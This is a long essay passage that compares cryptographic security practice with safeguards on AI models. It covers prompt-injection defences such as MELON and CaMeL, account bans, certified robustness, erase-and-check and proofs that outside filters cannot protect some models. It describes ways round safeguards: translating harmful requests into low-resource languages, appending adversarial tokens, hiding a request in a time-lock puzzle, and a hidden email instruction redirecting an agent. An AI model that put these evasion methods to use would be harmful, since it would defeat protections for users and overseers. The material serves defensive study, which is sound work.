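In Nasr and colleagues' tests of MELON, a defence against prompt injection, knowing the design raised the attackers' success rate from 76% to 95%. Secrecy therefore stopped about a fifth of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, which is useful but far from enough to make the defence strong. The figure could be quite different for a jailbreak filter, which defends against another kind of attack.

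Kerckhoffs's principle requires designers to assume that the enemy has their design, but it does not require them to publish it, so the two sides are closer than the sayings suggest. An AI company could follow the principle by giving a few outside teams complete copies of its filters, then reporting how long the filters withstood attack. The access that OpenAI gives AISI partly does this. Customers would have little reason to worry about leaks if a filter withstood these teams. If only these teams could break it, customers would know that their protection depended on a secret that the company might not be able to keep.

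Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* treats beating competitors and stopping attackers as separate motives. A company that won't describe its filter may have both, and outsiders usually have to rely on the company's own account of which matters more.

### Patches, bans and recorded messages

The developer of a hosted model can respond to an attack in ways that a cipher's designer can't. Users of OCB2 had to abandon it, because a repaired version would not have worked with their existing software. After Amazon's narrow jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic deployed a new classifier for every user within weeks.

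A developer can also limit how many times an attacker tries. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) warns that a safeguard that stops 99% of forbidden actions still leaves 1% for attackers to exploit. If the misses were random, an attacker would have a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. If the developer closed each account after five blocked attempts, one account would give the attacker about a 5% chance, and a 50% chance would take about 14 accounts. How well bans work therefore depends largely on how hard it is to open a new account. They also help less if the misses aren't random, because an attacker with a prompt that reliably gets through needs only one account.

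Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on what it finds. Many banks kept their keys in security modules, tamper-resistant computers that returned a warning when somebody seemed to be experimenting with them. Anderson (1993), in *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, found that few banks had written the software to pick up these warnings and pass them on.

Patching a cipher does not protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded. The eavesdropper can keep the encrypted traffic for decades and read it if somebody breaks the cipher. Anderson describes how banks protected the keys they exchanged each day with a longer-lived key. A Canadian study estimated that finding one of these longer-lived keys would cost about £30,000 in specialist computer time. Whoever found it could decrypt every customer PIN (the secret number for a bank card) that the bank had sent or received over the network under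 that key. A cipher must therefore remain strong for as long as its messages are worth reading, which is why agencies want organisations to adopt quantum-resistant encryption before anyone can build a suitable quantum computer.

A chatbot's refusal contains no hidden answer for a later attacker to recover. If someone breaks the safeguard next year, the attack works only on later requests, and only until the developer blocks it. Developers can therefore reasonably accept a safeguard they expect to fail occasionally, provided they notice failures quickly, but nobody should accept that from a cipher protecting medical records. Forgeries are more like jailbreaks in this respect, because a forged EPBC message is useful only while some receiver still accepts EPBC.

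But a patch doesn't undo the harm from information a jailbroken model has already given someone. If that information is a working method for making a weapon, one successful jailbreak may be enough, even if the developer closes the account an hour later. Patching is most valuable against harms that need continued access to the model, such as a long cyberattack. It does little for open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

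Rando and colleagues agree that patches are good for users, but each patch also makes it harder for researchers to compare published attacks or measure progress. Researchers can still use a 2013 attack on seven-round AES as a benchmark for new attacks, but the version of a model that a 2023 jailbreak targeted may no longer exist.

### What the examiners did not think to test

Even a fixed, public design with many critics can fail where none of them looked. Anderson became an expert witness when British bank customers sued over money that had vanished from their accounts. *Why Cryptosystems Still Fail* (Anderson, 2015) reports that 2,000 people were seeking £2 million from 13 banks. The banks tended to reply that their systems were never wrong, so the customers must be lying, mistaken or victims of their relatives.

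Anderson interviewed former bank staff and criminals, and studied the statements of victims. The designers of the cash-machine systems had prepared for criminals with the skills of a government codebreaking agency. In practice, almost nobody bothered to attack the cryptography:

- A bank clerk issued an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. The bank did not believe the customer, and the fraud came to light only when the clerk confessed.
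- One small institution gave every customer the same PIN because of a programming error. Nobody noticed for some time, since staff were careful never to see any PIN but their own.
- A large bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card without tying it to the account number. Criminals took fifteen years to work out that they could therefore use their own PIN with someone else's account.

Anderson concluded that the "threat model was completely wrong". A senior NSA scientist who heard him speak in April 1993 confirmed that the vast majority of security failures occur in implementation details.

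Some of these systems had also passed many formal inspections. One banking network scrambled its data only by adding a constant, and nobody objected for five years. More than 40 banks belonged to it, and Anderson presumed that their insurers, auditors and security consultants had read the specification. Their silence was weak evidence of security, because they either lacked the skill to see the problem or were not looking for one. Criminals' fifteen years of silence about the encrypted PINs was equally weak evidence. Taking either record as a sign of strength would have been the same mistake as trusting IOBC in 2010.

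The banks' denials also kept evidence from people who might have learned from it. In June 1992 a British minister said that errors affected at most 1 in 1.5 million cash-machine transactions. Pressure from the lawsuit raised the estimate in stages to 1 in 34,000, and Anderson guessed that the true rate was 1 in 10,000. At that rate, somebody who used a cash machine every week for 50 years would have about a one in four chance of experiencing an error.

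In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, Gaikwad (2026) argues that AI safety tests have a similar blind spot. A benchmark is a fixed list of harms, and an automated attacker can search that list thoroughly without revealing harms missing from it. Most standard lists are in English and come from a few countries.

To test this, Gaikwad took 75 harmful requests from a standard English benchmark, machine-translated them into five other languages, and gave them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. A second model classified each reply as safe or unsafe. The benchmark divides the requests into "standard" and "contextual" ones, and the contextual requests come with background text.

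| Language | Unsafe replies to 50 standard requests | Unsafe replies to 25 contextual requests | Total out of 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hindi | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Swahili | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Bengali | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Yoruba | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Tagalog | 2 | 3 | 5 |

The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in the other languages. If language made no difference, a gap this large would appear by chance only about 0.13% of the time. Someone who tested only in English would have reported no unsafe answers from a model that gave them repeatedly in every other language tried.

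The evidence is weaker than that small probability suggests. By the rule of three, zero unsafe answers to 75 English requests is consistent with a true rate of up to 4%. Most of the difference comes from the contextual requests. Among the standard requests alone, all 11 unsafe answers would fall outside English by chance about 13% of the time. The 375 replies are also not fully independent. Each request appears five times, so a few especially risky requests could account for many of the 35 unsafe answers.

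Gaikwad also acknowledges that no Yoruba speaker had checked the answers behind the model's high rate in that language, and that the classifier may make mistakes. It could have marked harmless replies as unsafe, particularly in languages it handles badly. Gaikwad still regards the results as a lower bound, because machine translation removes slang and local references that could have produced more unsafe answers. That may be true of the translation, but classifier errors could make the measured rate too high or too low. The experiment also tests only one small model, without the external filters that companies put around their leading products, so it doesn't show that those products fail in Swahili.

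Developers can fix this kind of weakness once they hear about it. Gaikwad cites a study from late 2023 in which translation produced a jailbreak rate of 79% on GPT-4, and considers the much lower rate in the new experiment consistent with developers having learned from such reports. The comparison is loose because the models and tests differ. Developers can also learn only from harms that someone reports, and public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on English-language news, so a patient in Lagos who gets dangerous advice in Yoruba is less likely to appear in them than a patient in London.

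Gaikwad proposes bringing in examiners from outside the developers' own community, arguing that cryptography needed outsiders too. Examples include attacks, published in 1996 and 1997, that recover a key by timing a device or provoking errors in its hardware. The history only partly supports this argument. Both papers appeared at leading cryptography conferences, so cryptographers evidently welcomed the new ideas quickly once someone had them. Gaikwad also asks benchmark makers to state which languages, legal systems and uses their benchmarks leave out. This would take almost no effort, and it would let a hospital in Nairobi see that an English test that found no problems did not cover the conversations its patients would have.

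## Can an AI safeguard have anything like a security proof?

Gaikwad's English benchmark missed the model's failures in Swahili because a test covers only the inputs it includes. A proof can cover every input of a stated kind, including those nobody thought to try. Machine-learning researchers have such proofs for image classifiers. The proofs guarantee that a model's output stays the same under every input change of a stated kind and size, a property called certified robustness.

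### A guarantee built from random noise

One method, randomised smoothing, works with almost any classifier. The defender makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has the classifier label them all, and takes the majority label. If an attacker's alteration is much smaller than the noise, most of the noisy copies could equally well have come from the original picture, so the alteration can change only a limited share of the labels.

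Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out that limit exactly. Suppose there are two possible labels, and a fraction p of the noisy copies get the winning one. The majority answer then cannot change for any alteration smaller than:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so R is about 1.16. The distance between the original and altered images is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. Within a distance of 1.16, an attacker could change 100 pixels by about 30 steps each on the usual scale of 255, or 1,000 pixels by about 9 each.

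The proof uses the worst classifier for the defender among those that give the winning label to a share p = 99% of the noisy copies. That classifier divides all possible pictures with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. After a change of size d, the winning label's share of the votes falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

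| Size of the alteration | Smallest possible share for the original label |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 63% |
| 1.16 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 25% |

A real classifier may be robust at greater distances, but Cohen and colleagues prove that p alone cannot guarantee robustness at any of them. The theorem assumes nothing about how the classifier works or about the attacker's search method or computing power.

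This theorem also connects the votes on random copies to the worst alteration nearby, which ordinary random testing does not do. We would have learned nothing about the attack on OCB2 from a billion failed random forgeries. The defender can only estimate p from a sample, so a certificate still has a small, chosen chance of being wrong. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the rule of three puts p at 99.7% or more with 95% confidence, which gives a distance of 1.37. With 100,000 unanimous copies, the distance would rise only to 2.0.

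Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Their classifier gave the right label with a certificate out to a distance of 0.5 for 49% of the pictures, and out to a distance of 3.0 for 12%. Certifying the larger distance also required more noise, which lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 67% to 44%.

A certificate is a stronger claim than a test result because a single counterexample refutes it. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that one more failure does not contradict a measured accuracy of 90% under attack, which already allows for failures. They also show that such an average can hide large differences between pictures. They mislabelled 1% of a model's training pictures, choosing ones that were likely to be difficult for the model. Attacks changed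 the model's answer for 37% of ordinary pictures, but restored the true label for 91% of the mislabelled pictures that the model had learned. Part of that gap probably comes from the mislabelling itself, because the model had to memorise a wrong answer for those pictures.

Certificates don't carry over from one model to another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compared models whose training differed only in the random numbers used. The share of inputs with a certificate had a standard deviation of up to 28.9% across models that read handwritten digits. In every paper the study surveyed, the claimed improvement was smaller than the standard deviation. A developer who retrains a filter would have to certify it again.

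### What a certificate leaves out

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security. A certificate gives a distance within which the label cannot change, but does not show that the label is right. A filter that labelled every request harmless would have a certificate for every request. An altered picture can also be certified if the attacker has pushed it far enough into the wrong category, so a certificate doesn't show whether anyone has tampered with the picture.

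Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where not to search. Attackers can also make changes that the chosen distance metric captures poorly, such as rotating a picture. Cullen and colleagues worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other precautions, resulting in "security theater".

They accept, as far as it goes, the reply that partial protection is still protection. The reply is stronger when the true labels are known, as they are in a test. Cohen and colleagues' 49% includes only pictures that the classifier labels correctly. For those pictures, leaving aside the small sampling error, no attacker who stays within the distance can succeed by any method, including methods nobody has invented yet, and no number of failed attacks could establish that. Security proofs for encryption modes also cover only the attacks in their definitions,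 and engineers still find them useful. The remaining objection is mostly to how people advertise certificates.

For jailbreaks the objection is much more serious, because jailbreakers have no reason to limit how much they change a prompt. Distance between texts is also a poor measure of how much their meanings differ. "How do I detect a forged signature?" and "How do I make a forged signature?" differ by one word, and a filter certified against every one-word change would have to treat them alike. Translating the second question into Swahili changes every word but leaves the request the same.

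### Attempts to certify language filters

Researchers have tried to certify filters for language models. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced erase-and-check, which deletes many different sets of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a prompt, runs an ordinary safety filter on each shortened version, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. Suppose the filter flags a harmful request, and an attacker adds up to 20 tokens at the end to disguise it. One of the shortened versions is the original request, so erase-and-check is certain to block the prompt.

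This guarantee is sound, but the number of checks it requires grows quickly. Covering up to 20 tokens at the end of a prompt takes 21 checks, while covering three tokens anywhere in a 100-token prompt takes 166,751. More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check independently flagged 1% of harmless text, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. The guarantee also does not cover a request that the ordinary filter fails to recognise.

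SmoothLLM is closer to randomised smoothing. It randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's replies. Its certificate assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually instead of dropping to zero. It replaces the assumption with a weaker one based on measurements of two known kinds of jailbreak. The new certificate is more realistic, but it still depends on character changes disrupting future jailbreaks as easily as they disrupt those two. Attackers who know about the defence can look for jailbreaks that survive more changes.

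Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide random words instead. In one version, each copy of the prompt keeps 70% of the user's tokens, and a majority vote decides whether to refuse. They report that the decision is certain to survive changes to 14.6 tokens on average. But a single changed token appears in 70% of the copies, which is a majority, so we can't rule out that it decides the vote unless we know more about the model.

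The paper's own proof leads to the same conclusion. Let ρ be the share of copies that leave out the changed token, here 0.3. The theorem requires the winning answer to lead by only 1 − 2ρ = 0.4, but the proof requires a lead of more than 2(1 − ρ) = 1.4, which is impossible because a lead cannot exceed 1. As with OCB2, a reader could find the problem by checking the proof line by line.

*Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter's internal representation of texts instead of measuring distance between the texts. A neural filter turns each text into a long list of numbers, which its last layer combines into a harmfulness score. Kezins and colleagues trained three filters to detect toxic language, ran 10,000 known toxic texts through each, treated each list of numbers as a point, and drew boxes around the points. The lowest score in a box is always at a corner and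 is easy to calculate. If that score is above the filter's threshold, the filter is certain to flag every text whose point falls in the box.

None of the three filters passed, although the largest, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had caught all 100 toxic texts in an ordinary test. Some of the 10,000 texts already scored far below the thresholds, and a box that contains even one missed text cannot pass. Kezins and colleagues also calculated a looser, probabilistic guarantee, which covered 90% of the modelled toxic region for one filter, 80% for the Llama filter and 55% for the third.

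Even a box that passed would help only against texts whose points fall inside it. A single box for the Llama filter contained 23% of the toxic texts that had not been used to draw it, and an attacker would look for harmful texts outside the box. The method also checks only the last layer, so it doesn't cover how the rest of the filter turns a text into numbers.

A different guarantee is possible for a chatbot with a narrow job. *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren et al., 2025) describes a way to cap the probability that a model produces text outside its intended subject, even under attack. This could suit a customer-support bot, because the company only has to define what counts as customer support, not what counts as harm. It would not suit a general assistant that is supposed to discuss chemistry.

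### The missing hard problem

A security proof for an encryption mode assumes that the cipher inside it is secure. A comparable proof for a filter would show that anyone who could find a jailbreak could also solve some problem that many capable people have tried and failed to solve. Researchers have not agreed on any such problem.

Villa and colleagues recall that cryptography was once in a similar position. Designers defended their algorithms with informal arguments, and people considered an algorithm secure until somebody broke it. Complexity theory later provided precise definitions and well-studied problems to build on. Villa and colleagues prove that the designer of an AI system can divide its security goals among separate modules and combine the results, but each module still needs its own guarantee.

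The obvious assumption for a filter's security proof, that nobody can find a harmful request the filter will miss, only restates what the proof is meant to establish. Cryptographers make a similar assumption about AES, but AES has stayed the same through decades of attacks, while filters keep changing. AISI found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by December 2025, so the assumption would have been false for all of them.

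Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee that doesn't assume any computational problem is hard to solve, so it holds against attackers with unlimited computing power. However, the guarantee covers only small changes to the input.

### Proofs that some models cannot be filtered

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses hard problems from cryptography to prove that no outside filter can make certain models safe. Its main result depends on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a long, predictable time to solve. In the classic version from 1996, the solver has to square a number t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n, the product of two large primes. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can use a shortcut, which for a 2,048-bit n needs about 2,000 squarings even if t is a trillion.

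Suppose a prompt looks innocent but contains a harmful request locked inside such a puzzle. A model with enough time could solve the puzzle and follow the request, but a filter that has to run much faster than the model could not tell the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues prove related results for other kinds of filter.

| What the filter does | What the proof assumes | Which filters fail |
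|---|---|---|
| Screens prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Those much faster than the model |
| Screens prompts to a model that shares a secret key with the attacker | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | All efficient ones |
| Screens prompts to a model with a public key | Public-key encryption exists | All efficient ones |
| Screens answers | Time-lock puzzles exist | All efficient ones, even some slower than the model |
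| Rewrites prompts | A hidden watermark can survive the rewriting | Efficient ones limited to such rewriting |

These are in effect security proofs for the attacker, and they can fail in the same way as any others. If factoring large numbers became easy, the classic time-lock puzzle would stop working, although newer versions rely on lattice problems instead.

The theorems show that models like these can exist, but not that today's chatbots are among them. Ball and colleagues designed the models for the proofs and concede that the models' behaviour may be contrived. For the result about answers, they also constructed the definition of harm. But they argue that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum network through a flaw that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity.

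Under their assumptions, the results rule out a general proof that a fast outside filter can protect every model, but they do not show that Anthropic's classifiers must fail. A proof that a filter works would have to use facts about the particular model, and Ball and colleagues conclude that a filter with no access to the model's internals is not enough. They also see little point in a filter as powerful as the model, because its owner could use the filter in place of the untrusted model. Developers may still have practical reasons to want one, but running it on every message would take a lot of computation.

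### Limiting what the system can do

A designer can also restrict the software around the model instead of relying on the model's judgement. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this to ordinary computer security, which relies on small components that always behave the same way. For example, a processor can mark part of its memory as data and will then never run anything stored there as a program. They think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a component as unpredictable as a language model.

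CaMeL, a 2025 design for protecting AI agents against prompt injection, puts fixed rules outside the models. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material but cannot use tools. A separate program, the interpreter, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a set of rules before every action.

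Suppose a user asks the agent to send some meeting notes to Anna, and the notes contain a hidden instruction to send them to a stranger. The instruction may completely fool the second model, but that model cannot send anything or alter the plan. If it returns the stranger's address instead of Anna's, the interpreter has recorded that the address came from an untrusted document, and a rule can forbid sending mail to such addresses. The protection does not depend on anyone recognising the attack. On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks and completed about as many tasks as before.

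In principle, somebody could prove that no email ever goes to an address from an untrusted document, whatever the two models produce. The interpreter is not yet ready for such a proof. CaMeL's plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that some of Python's features prevent strong guarantees about where data can flow. It recommends a simpler, purpose-built language. The proof would also cover only the rules that somebody had written, so a hidden instruction could still make the second model give Anna a false summary of the notes.

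CaMeL does much less against jailbreaks. It assumes that the user is honest and that documents may contain malicious instructions, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. If the harm lies in the text of an answer, the interpreter has no later action to block. Restrictions on tools can still limit the damage a jailbroken agent does. For example, it can't empty a bank account if it has no way to make payments.

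### From crash tests to proofs

Proofs about ordinary software used to be too expensive for most projects. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs use). According to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026), the proofs are 180 million lines long. A proof checker can check them without anyone having to read them.

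The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Even if fuzzing finds nothing, the next input might cause a crash. During the project, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 of the test programs' entry points and every input smaller than 64 megabytes. Testing could only sample these inputs, because there are more than 2^500,000,000 of them. For each one, the proofs show that the program finishes normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

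These guarantees apply to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so a real machine that behaves differently could still crash. They also don't show that the program gives the right answer, so a library that opens every picture without crashing might still display the wrong colours. The project could succeed on this scale because "does not crash" has an exact meaning that a computer can check.

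### What could be proved about a safeguard

Many claims about safeguards concern ordinary software, and AI companies could plausibly use the same methods to prove some of them. These methods seem less likely to work for claims about what a filter recognises.

| Claim about a safeguard | Could a proof support it? |
|---|---|
| Every reply passes through the filter before the user sees it | Yes |
| The system closes an account after five blocked requests | Yes, though the same person may open another |
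| The agent never sends a private file to an address it found on a web page | Yes, if the software labels files and addresses correctly |
| The filter still blocks a request it recognises after someone adds up to 20 tokens at the end | Yes, with erase-and-check |
| The filter recognises every request for help with a biological weapon | No |
| Nobody will find a universal jailbreak | No |

The provable claims are worth having because an AI company could make the kind of mistake Anderson found in banks' systems, for example by leaving one route to its model without a filter. A proof would rule out that mistake if the requirements covered that route.

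According to *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), proving the harder claims would require writing an exact safety specification and a mathematical model of the world, then showing that the AI system's outputs meet the specification in that model. For biological weapons, the specification would have to define dangerous help, and the model would have to predict what a reader could do with each answer. An error in either could make a correct proof useless in practice, as happened when Lindell's proof for Bluetooth assumed a check that real devices did not make.
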